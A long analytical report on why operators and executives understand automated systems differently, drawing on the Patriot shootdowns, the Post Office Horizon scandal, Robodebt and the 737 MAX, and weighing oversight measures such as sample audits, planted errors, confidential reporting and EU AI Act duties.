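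*The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses Bainbridge's worry as a formula. In its model, people gain skill by working through cases that the AI gets wrong, and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill, they have to do at least a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases without relying on the AI, where π is how often the AI fails, φ is how much people learn from a failure, and γ is how fast skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, people have to do half of the cases themselves when the AI fails on 10% of them, and 91% when it fails on 1%.

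Those figures assume that people learn nothing from checking correct output. *The Institutional Window* acknowledges that they might, and shows that a more reliable AI still requires more practice unless people learn as much from correct output as from a failure. But the effect can be small. If they learn a fifth as much from checking a correct output as from working through a failure, the required shares are 26% and 32%. So a company that wants its handlers to stay skilled should care a great deal whether they read the file or only glance at the summary.

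### Experience and rank

Experience and rank often rise together, but they affect error detection differently. A senior radiologist has usually read far more images than a junior one and still reads them. The mammography and aneurysm studies suggest that this experience helps, though not always by much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in which the least experienced readers followed wrong AI ratings in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had only two readers, and the gap is 7 cases out of 60, so it could easily be chance. Readers did little better when they gave their own rating before seeing the AI's, abandoning a correct first rating in 33.9% of cases.

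An executive at an insurer may have spent years handling claims or may never have handled one. Bainbridge points out that even a supervisor called in to help an operator can't take over without practice. An executive who last opened a claim file five years ago may have forgotten a lot and won't know how the current tool tends to behave. One who came from finance or marketing would have known little about handling claims to begin with.

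A manager who used to be a handler may still have one advantage over the newest staff. She learned to read claim files before the tool existed, whereas someone hired last month may have seen only files that came with a summary. Even if she is slow and out of date, she might notice that an injury is missing. If companies stop teaching new handlers to work without the tool, this advantage will grow for a while and then disappear as the people who have it retire.

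## What incident investigations found about who understood the system

After a serious failure, investigators can read internal emails and question people under oath, so they can sometimes establish who knew about a fault before it did harm. No survey can do this. The main facts in each case below are who knew how the system could fail, who had the power to act, and what separated the two groups.

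In-depth official inquiries have mostly dealt with older automation. The four main cases are a missile system, an accounting system, a method of calculating welfare debts and a flight-control function. All four followed rules that people had written, with little or no machine learning.

### The Patriot missile system

Patriot is the U.S. Army's main air and missile defense system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for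 another.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to control each step. Experts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Hawley says the Army left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot.

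In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the known problems of automation and urged system and training developers to be cautious with automatic mode. He says his warning had no effect. The Army then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft had declined.

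During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, U.S. Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died.

The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, though it seemed to the jet's crew to be working. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

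After that, Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know that the order would cause a launch or forgot in the heat of the moment.

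The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the war. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which was one for every 20,500 flights but two of the 11 targets it fired on. A crew that had watched thousands of aircraft pass safely could easily have believed that the system almost never made this mistake.

In 2004, an Army research team that included Hawley examined the shootdowns. It blamed crews for misuse and designers for "undisciplined automation", which is essentially what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. But in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley stresses that the crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged. He writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that Patriot's culture emphasized "trusting the system without question".

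So commanders and crews both trusted the system too much, while a specialist outside the chain of command had foreseen trouble. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify targets, but this information never reached crew training. Hawley says users either weren't told or did little about it. He also says the Army's human-factors staff, his own profession, missed "the elephants in the middle of the room". Their reviews still treated Patriot as a manually operated system after it had become largely automatic.

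The Defense Science Board also blamed weak data links and poor friend-or-foe identification equipment. That equipment had performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. People with the power to act may well have known about this problem. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a target. It prevents automatic launches without the drawbacks of putting launchers on standby. But a heavy missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. The board judged Patriot's defense against missiles in 2003 a substantial success.

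The wider problem continued after the war. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, crews still hit friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley reports that the request to release the software barely addressed the human problems the test revealed.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

At the British Post Office, the people using the Horizon accounting software noticed its faults, and management denied they existed. The Post Office began installing Horizon, which Fujitsu now runs, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon's figures.

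Many subpostmasters reported shortfalls they couldn't explain. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him over the missing money and won in 2007, and the legal costs bankrupted him.

Subpostmasters could tell that something was wrong but rarely what. A shortfall might come from a software bug, a counting mistake or a dishonest employee, and the screen looked the same in each case. Fujitsu's support engineers knew more and kept a log of known errors. They could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

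In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. According to notes from the discussion, telling branches about it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's data. That autumn, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

Subpostmasters were unlikely to discover such a bug by comparing notes. The Post Office had roughly 12,000 branches, so this bug affected about one in 200. If affected branches were spread evenly, a subpostmaster who knew 20 others would have had about a 10% chance of knowing anyone else with the problem. Many recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had it. The Post Office and Fujitsu could have pooled the complaints, but the Post Office was also prosecuting people who complained.

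In 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that the original Horizon was not "remotely robust". He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

In the first volume of his public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, Wyn Williams concluded that a number of "senior, and not so senior" Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless presented Horizon's data as always accurate.

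An executive who should have known about a bug, but didn't, needs better information. That remedy won't work for an executive who knew about the bug and denied it.

The subpostmasters were right that Horizon had faults, but they weren't necessarily right about every shortfall. When Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024, the government accepted that this might clear some people who were guilty. Operators' complaints were good evidence that the system needed an independent check, but they weren't always enough to establish what had happened in a particular branch on a particular day.

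### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for the next six months while she had no income. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported no income. The scheme could then demand that she repay benefits she was entitled to, unless she found old payslips to prove the calculation wrong.

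Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a royal commission on the scheme and reported in 2023. She found that some staff who handled these cases had recognized the problem and objected. One of them, compliance officer Colleen Taylor, wrote directly to the head of her department in early 2017 to explain what was going wrong. The government continued to rely on averaging until November 2019.

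Taylor's warning went straight to the top, bypassing the chain of managers where reports usually get lost, but it still didn't stop the scheme. Being able to warn senior leaders directly helps only if they are willing to act on bad news.

Government lawyers also gave a warning. In late 2014, before the scheme began, they advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 left out that advice, and Holmes found that the cabinet had been misled. In this case, important knowledge was lost between specialists and ministers, without passing through the frontline.

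The failure was also unusually easy to understand. The software did the arithmetic its designers had asked for, and anyone, including senior officials without technical expertise, could have seen the flaw by working through one example of a person with irregular income. But the government had counted on savings from the scheme, which gave officials a reason not to look for problems. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$721 million.

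### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX case, the pilots were the people who had been told least about the system. Boeing had added a function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots were also unlikely to learn about it from experience, because it almost never activated in normal flight. By contrast, the airline pilots that Sarter and Woods studied knew that their flight computer existed.

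Some people at Boeing knew much more. The U.S. House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. He considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether relying on one sensor made MCAS vulnerable.

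That knowledge didn't reach everyone at Boeing who needed it. In March 2016, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual. His messages from November suggest he had only just learned that engineers had expanded MCAS to operate at low speeds as well. Someone who asked what Boeing knew could have got quite different answers from a test pilot, an engineer and the person responsible for the manual.

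The day before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they regained control by switching off the motor that MCAS used. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out the stall warning and the switch they had used. The mechanics and the next crew therefore didn't know how serious the fault had been.

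Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor, as Boeing's instructions advised, but couldn't regain control. Operators who have to respond to a failure mode need to be told about it, but that may not be enough when they have seconds to act and the aircraft is already hard to fly.

In December 2018, FAA analysts calculated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. That decision may have been badly wrong, but the people who made it weren't simply unaware of the risk.

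### What carries over to AI

The organizational problems in these cases could happen with any technology. A claims executive can dismiss complaints about a language model as easily as the Post Office dismissed complaints about Horizon. A vendor can leave a known weakness out of its instructions, and a department that has promised savings can ignore its own lawyers.

Investigators may find it harder to establish who knew about an AI system's failure, because sometimes nobody will have known. Engineers could trace Horizon's bugs to particular code, and MCAS's weakness followed from its design. A language model may leave an injury out of its summary of one file in 50, for no reason that its developer can identify. The developer may know the general error rate but be unable to predict which files the model will get wrong.

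Using an AI system can make complaints easier to investigate. If an insurer keeps the claim files and can still run the same version of the model, it can test a handler's complaint on hundreds of old cases. Subpostmasters had no such access to Horizon. An insurer that received a complaint and didn't run the test would have less excuse than an executive who never heard about the problem.

### A study of workplace AI incidents

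De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, examined a larger set of cases in much less depth. They started with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. Using OpenAI's GPT-5, they identified 286 that happened at work, and 214 of those involved a task from their list, such as analyzing employment data.

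They also asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have for each task. The traits came in 12 opposing pairs, such as practical versus imaginative and fast versus explainable. The language model then judged from the news reports whether the AI had shown the trait workers did not want, and whether the incident would have happened without that trait.

In 179 of the 214 incidents (83.6%), the answers linked the incident to an unwanted trait. The most common mismatch was a "basic" system when workers wanted a "precise" one. In legal work, the systems were often too imaginative. One South African legal team used a research tool that made up court cases, which then appeared in an urgent filing.

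The 83.6% figure is less striking than it looks. The researchers defined "basic" as fast and simple even if less perfect, and "precise" as highly skilled, so almost any AI mistake could count as a lack of precision, and few workers would ask for a system that makes more mistakes. The South African incident also wouldn't have happened if the lawyers had looked up the cases. An incident can have several necessary causes, so a high percentage for unwanted traits doesn't mean users' mistakes were rare.

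De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also conclude that developers may have been responsible for about 74% of the mismatched tasks, though their counts (293 of 378) give 77.5%. The developers they surveyed had not necessarily built any of the systems involved. The figure means that developers in general tended to prefer the trait that went wrong. It doesn't show that the people who built a particular system chose that trait deliberately or knew it was dangerous.

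The researchers checked a sample of the model's judgments about traits and mostly agreed with them. But they were reviewing answers the model had already given. If automation bias affects researchers as it affects radiologists, this kind of check could overstate the model's accuracy.

The study's evidence about systems that workers couldn't override is also thin. It describes one case, sourced to a single essay on the blogging site Medium, in which an AI system that decided when to send engineers into the field raised false alarms. The team in charge of the automation couldn't turn it off, even in situations that only a human operator could understand. If the essay is accurate, this is a clear example of operators who recognized a failure and had no power to stop it.

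Incidents in human resources offer a little more support. Ten involved analyzing employment data, and in about seven of those, the system's decisions were treated as final although workers wanted to be able to challenge them. In one, Amazon's software dismissed delivery drivers largely on measures such as punctuality, with little human involvement. An engineer quoted in news coverage said people inside Amazon thought the program's benefits far outweighed the "collateral damage". If that was accurate, some people at the company knew about the harm and accepted it.

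The study compares workers with developers and has no separate group of executives, so it can't show whether executives or operators understood the systems better. To find that out, investigators would need the internal messages and test results behind the incidents, which news reports seldom contain. No public investigation of a workplace AI system appears to have documented what each rank knew as thoroughly as the Horizon and Robodebt inquiries did.

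### Hindsight and the choice of cases

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. The board had months to examine information that he had to interpret in seconds. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was.

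Hawley's account of his own warning needs the same caution. He says that in 2004 one of the Army's investigators told him his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. The version published as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, cites research from after 1992, so we can't tell from it exactly what the original said.

A better record is *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), written for an Army research institute and published almost nine years before the shootdowns. Hawley named Patriot as a system whose operators had become supervisors of a computer, and warned that poorly designed automation can make operators lose their skills and their track of the situation, and can even lead to "catastrophic system failure". Hawley also wrote that military users tended to train people for automated systems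 much as they had for manual ones.

Hawley identified the general danger in advance, and an Army institute had his warning on file. He didn't predict when or how often Patriot would shoot down friendly aircraft. He says his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make, but very weak at predicting their number and timing. A commander in 1994 would have had to weigh a general warning against Patriot's apparent recent success in war.

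Documents written before the harm are the best protection against hindsight bias. Examples include the legal advice on Robodebt, the notes about Horizon's bug and the FAA's estimate of future crashes. Statements made afterwards are weaker evidence, whether they come from an executive who says nobody could have known or an operator who says everybody knew.

Even genuine early warnings can seem more reliable than they are if we look only at disasters. Suppose specialists write warnings about 200 systems, and 20 later fail badly. Inquiries into those 20 failures would each find an ignored warning. Someone who read only the inquiries would think such warnings were always right, although nine in ten were not followed by a serious failure.

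Acting on every warning could still be worthwhile. If 20 out of 200 warnings would otherwise lead to failures costing $50 million each, and the company could prevent them by spending $1 million on each warning, it would spend $200 million to avoid $1 billion in losses. But an executive who ignored one warning might have been making a reasonable bet, especially if earlier warnings had proved wrong.

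The selection of cases probably makes executives look worse than they are. Nobody holds a public inquiry when a manager listens to an operator and fixes a fault, or when an operator wrongly blames a system and a manager is right to keep using it. Most companies also resolve their mistakes privately. Even the Commonwealth Bank dispute produced no detailed account of what each manager had known.

We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often executives or operators are right. But the cases show that people in very different parts of an organization can know about a failure, and that telling the people in charge doesn't guarantee they will act.

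| Case | Who knew of the failure | Who could act | What lay between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Testers knew it could misclassify targets; Hawley foresaw the human problems | Army commanders, developers and trainers | Confidence after 1991; test results that never reached crew training |
| Horizon | Subpostmasters saw unexplained shortfalls; Fujitsu engineers knew of bugs; some Post Office staff knew or should have known | Post Office and Fujitsu management | Isolated users, public denials and the risk to court cases |
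| Robodebt | Some frontline staff; government lawyers | Department heads and ministers | Legal advice left out of the proposal; expected savings; dismissed warnings |
| 737 MAX | Some Boeing engineers and test pilots; the FAA after the first crash | Boeing management and the FAA | Knowledge scattered within Boeing; no mention in the manual; a decision to keep flying during the fix |

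## Measures that narrow the gap and the evidence for them

A company that wants its executives and operators to understand an AI system better has to work out what information each group lacks and whether anyone would act on it. Better information would have helped the 737 MAX pilots, who didn't know MCAS existed, but it would have done little for officials who had already received a warning about Robodebt. Most of the measures below come from aviation, hospitals, factories or airport security, and there is little evidence for using them with AI.

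### Auditing a random sample

An audit like the one described earlier, in which experienced handlers redo a random sample of files, gives the true error rate. The handlers should work without seeing the tool's summaries, because otherwise they might repeat its mistakes.

If an audit of 400 files finds 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. That range is wide, but it is enough to correct an executive who believes the rate is 1%. In the earlier cost example, that belief cost the insurer $47,800 for every 10,000 files. The audit costs $8,000 if each file takes 20 minutes at $1 a minute.

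A second sample, taken after handlers have checked the summaries, shows how many errors the handlers catch. If 5% of summaries are wrong before the check and 2% afterward, handlers catch 60% of the errors. An executive who sees only the 2% might credit the tool for the low error rate and cut the staff who correct its summaries.

Audits are poor at finding rare failures. Even finding no mistakes in 3,000 files is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. After the vendor updates the model, the insurer can run the new version on the files it has already audited. That costs much less than a fresh audit because the correct summaries already exist.

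### Pooling reports and logs

A shared log helps people find patterns in rare failures. Among the 500 handlers in the earlier example, it could show that most failures involve handwritten notes. A firm with ten handlers would see only about two failures a year, so the vendor might be the only one able to see the pattern, and only if its customers report what they find.

Automatic logs record what the tool wrote but not whether it was right. A company can get some evidence of accuracy by counting how often handlers add an injury the tool left out, but a low count could mean either that the tool is accurate or that the handlers are checking carelessly.

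Someone also has to read the reports. If 500 handlers each send two a week and each report takes three minutes to read, that is 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job. If nobody has that job, handlers will probably notice that nothing happens and stop sending them. Reading every report marked serious and a random tenth of the rest would take much less time, although it would miss some failures that handlers had wrongly marked as minor.

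### Planting known errors

Airports use software called threat image projection to measure how often screeners miss weapons. It adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener afterward that the weapon was not real. An insurer could similarly measure how often claims handlers miss errors by deleting an injury from a correct summary, seeing whether the handler notices, and restoring it before anyone acts on the claim.

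Planted errors may also help people stay alert. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, volunteers searched simulated X-rays of bags for weapons that rarely appeared. They missed fewer weapons if they had short bursts of practice in which weapons appeared often and they got full feedback. The practice worked by making them more willing to report a weapon, which also tends to produce more false alarms. The experiments don't show whether the benefit would last through months of office work.

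If the tool gets 1% of 10,000 files wrong and handlers catch 40% of the errors, 60 errors get through. If planting errors in another 4% of the files raised the detection rate to 80%, only 20 would get through. Handlers would spend about 20 hours on the 400 planted errors, at three minutes each, which would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour. The higher detection rate would save $20,000 if each missed error costs $500. The doubling of the detection rate is an assumption, but catching three more errors would be enough to cover the cost.

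The measurement fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Handlers could catch 90% of planted wrong dates and still miss most of the injuries the tool leaves out. Planting copies of errors that audits have found would reduce this problem.

Staff may reasonably see planted errors as surveillance, and the results are a poor basis for judging individuals. A handler who catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a year has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so a ranking of handlers would partly reflect luck. The combined results for all 500 handlers would be precise enough to show whether the time limit is too short.

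### Confidential reporting

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of near misses from pilots and others in aviation. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes identifying details and sends out warnings. The FAA waives the penalty for a reported violation if it was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and if the person reported it within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years.

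A system like this could reveal failures that operators notice but are afraid to report. At the insurer, a handler could report that the tool had left out an injury without having to explain to their manager why they hadn't opened the file.

The large number of reports that pilots submit is good evidence that protection makes people willing to report. It is harder to show how many accidents the system has prevented, because aviation became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

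Confidentiality is harder to keep inside one company. If one team of five handles every file with handwritten notes, a report about those notes practically identifies its source. An industry body could hide the source better and pool reports from small insurers.

The insurer would have to decide which behavior to protect. Aviation's protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, and handlers who skip the file usually know they are doing it. But if they skip it because they have only two minutes per summary, the executive who set that limit needs to know. The insurer might therefore protect handlers who report shortcuts that their workload practically forces on them, but still discipline those who approve summaries unread when they have plenty of time.

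### Authority to stop the system

Giving operators the authority to stop an AI tool lets them act on what they already know, though it doesn't teach them anything new. It can also inform executives, because a stopped tool is harder to overlook than a line in a monthly report. In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the assembly line stops if they can't fix it in time. Patriot's Weapon Safe setting gives operators a narrower power by preventing the missile system from firing without their consent.

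A good policy for pausing an AI tool will produce many false alarms. Suppose a handler suspects a new fault and pauses the tool for half a day, while colleagues write 200 summaries by hand at an extra $2 each. The pause costs $400. If the fault is real and would have let an extra $500 error through in one file in 20, the pause prevents $5,000 in errors. Pausing is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 8%. The policy would still save money if nine pauses in ten were unnecessary, but an executive who saw that figure might be tempted to require a manager's approval.

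Stopping the tool is safe only if people can do the work without it. Handlers hired after the tool arrived may write worse summaries than the faulty tool does, which is another reason to give them regular practice. A team may leave its formal right to stop the tool unused if every pause counts against its usage target. In some systems, failures unfold too fast for a stop button to help.

### Executives who do the frontline task

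An executive who checks summaries herself learns how the tool fails on real files and how long the errors take to notice. If 5% of summaries are wrong and she checks 50, she has a 92% chance of seeing at least one bad summary. She may not recognize it, particularly if she has never handled claims. A better exercise would give her audited files with known errors and the same two minutes per file that her staff get, then show her what she missed.

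The close match between senior and frontline physicians' safety ratings gives this idea some support, but a stronger test had worse results. In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2015), Tucker and Singer studied a program that sent senior managers at 19 randomly selected hospitals to watch frontline work and ask about problems. The program made performance worse on average, though results were better where managers took responsibility for getting problems fixed and where staff started with problems that were easy to solve.

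Those managers watched the work rather than doing it, so the result may not fully apply to an executive who does it. But it suggests that an executive's day with the files should lead to a decision, such as a longer time limit for complicated claims. She may also generalize too much from her small sample. Her 50 files could easily contain no errors or five, and a vivid experience may persuade her more than an audit of 400 files would.

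### Training with difficult cases and feedback

General courses on AI do little to protect against particular errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial still followed wrong recommendations after their course. Practice on cases the tool gets wrong, with the right answer given after each one, looks more promising, and the programmers' improvement after feedback is some evidence for it. Horowitz told Defense One that the West Point results suggest training "could be effective", but that study didn't test training.

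The practice files should include plenty of correct summaries, because someone who trains on files that are half wrong may start rejecting good work. Trainers should also tell people the tool's real error rate and replace old examples after an update.

Employers may think they already provide enough AI training. INFORMS's *The AI Divide at Work* (2026) cites a survey in which 72% of employers said their employees had at least adequate AI training, compared with 53% of workers. The figures can't show who is right, since an executive might consider an hour's video adequate while a handler might expect practice with real files.

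### Whether junior staff can teach their seniors

Some companies ask junior employees to teach their seniors about new technology. This has worked well in the past, according to Katherine Kellogg of MIT, because junior employees experiment with new tools and have fewer habits from the old ones.

In *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*, Kellogg, Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues (2024) questioned whether this kind of teaching works for generative AI. They interviewed 78 junior consultants in July and August 2023, according to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*. The consultants had one or two years' experience and had just taken part in an experiment in which they used GPT-4 to advise a fictional clothing retailer. The researchers asked them what problems AI might create between them and their managers, and how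 to deal with those problems.

In general, the juniors proposed changes to people's routines on a particular project, while the experts proposed changes to the system or the whole company. To deal with inaccurate output, the juniors suggested using AI to improve material that people had written instead of having it write from scratch. Experts wanted leaders to choose uses where the risk of error was acceptable. The juniors also suggested training users to check results, while experts were more inclined to choose models that link to their sources.

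The study did not test whether either set of suggestions worked. According to VentureBeat, the paper says that the juniors' tactics "ran counter to those recommended by experts in GenAI technology at the time", but that counts against the tactics only if the experts were right. Source links, for example, help readers check a statement in a summary but don't help them notice an injury that the summary left out. A handler who has learned to open the file would be more likely to find it.

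The researchers compared the juniors with AI experts, not with senior consultants, so the interviews also can't show that the seniors knew more. The Decoder attributes the juniors' unsuitable suggestions to a lack of technical expertise and experience. Their managers had more consulting experience, but may have had no more technical expertise. The juniors had used GPT-4 for one experiment, so the study provides little evidence about people who have used a tool every day for a year. Many frontline operators are also more experienced than these juniors, since a claims handler may have done the job for 20 years.

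Later work adds to the doubts about juniors but does not show that their seniors know much more. In Section's June 2026 test, few individual contributors were proficient with AI, and managers scored barely higher. *From Challenge to Change* (2025) recommends mentoring between generations and says it could improve how junior and experienced staff work together, but it does not test whether mentoring improves anyone's knowledge of AI.

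It seems sensible to let junior staff teach what they are in a position to know. A new handler can show the head of claims that the tool confuses files with two claimants, and that colleagues often skip the file when they are busy. But the handler has no special knowledge of which vendor to choose or how many errors the insurer can tolerate. Lifshitz-Assaf criticized leaders for "over-trusting the juniors" and leaving such questions to them.

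### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that supply AI systems (providers) and organizations that use them (deployers). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy and postponed its duties on human oversight.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of AI systems in general | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff | Since February 2025, in the weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
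| Article 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, deployers' duties | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent overseers with training, authority and support; monitoring; logs kept for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

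The 2027 date covers sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants. The 2028 date covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. EU lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so as of December 2026 neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover Patriot.

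Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. It now requires measures to support literacy, and companies don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers said a strict duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones. The European think tank interface argued, while the change was still provisional, that it would reduce companies' legal exposure but leave "AI literacy" poorly defined. The old version may also have been hard to enforce, since nobody had defined a sufficient level.

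None of the three articles specifies a rank. Article 4 covers a company's staff, and according to Inside Privacy, the European Commission's guidance on the earlier version called for organizations to train anyone directly dealing with AI systems. That group clearly includes a claims handler and an executive who uses AI, but less clearly an executive who buys a system, sets the time for checking it and never uses it. According to the introduction to the amending law, literacy should help people make "informed decisions regarding the deployment of AI systems". Executives largely make those decisions, but Article 4 has no separate requirement for the people who make them.

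The oversight rules require more knowledge, again mostly from the people closest to the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents certain serious risks. The order to suspend will often come from executives, so they need reports from the overseers even if the law doesn't require them to understand the system themselves.

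Awareness of automation bias may not protect people much, since participants in the soldier-detection experiment knew the detector's error rate and still followed the detector too often. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a vendor can put a clear warning on the screen, but the insurer decides how long handlers have to act on it.

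The Act's incident reports will also leave out most of what aviation's system collects. Deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. If a handler notices that an injury is missing from a claim and adds it back before anyone decides the claim, the harm is prevented and there is no serious incident to report. The insurer would have to collect those cases voluntarily.

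### The US framework

In February 2026, the US Labor Department issued an AI literacy framework that sets out content areas and teaching principles. It is guidance for training programs and places no legal duty on employers. According to INFORMS, the framework emphasizes continued learning and equipping managers and others to support that learning. So managers have an explicit role, but mainly in helping other people learn. A manager could fulfill that role by arranging a good course for handlers and still not know how often the tool leaves out an injury.

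### Oversight that exists only on paper

A company can satisfy an auditor's first question about oversight by naming someone responsible. According to an article from IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, teams asked about Article 26 often point to an organizational chart and wrongly assume that is enough.

Suppose the insurer appoints one skilled overseer to check 10,000 summaries a month. With 140 hours a month for checking, she has about 50 seconds per summary. Under the earlier model of checking time, she would catch about a third of the errors, and proper checking would take six people.

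One overseer could do more good by auditing 400 files at 20 minutes each, which would take about 133 hours. She would catch few errors directly, but she would estimate the error rate accurately enough to tell the executives that they need five more people. The audit would still be wasted if the executives ignored her report and left the time limit at 50 seconds.
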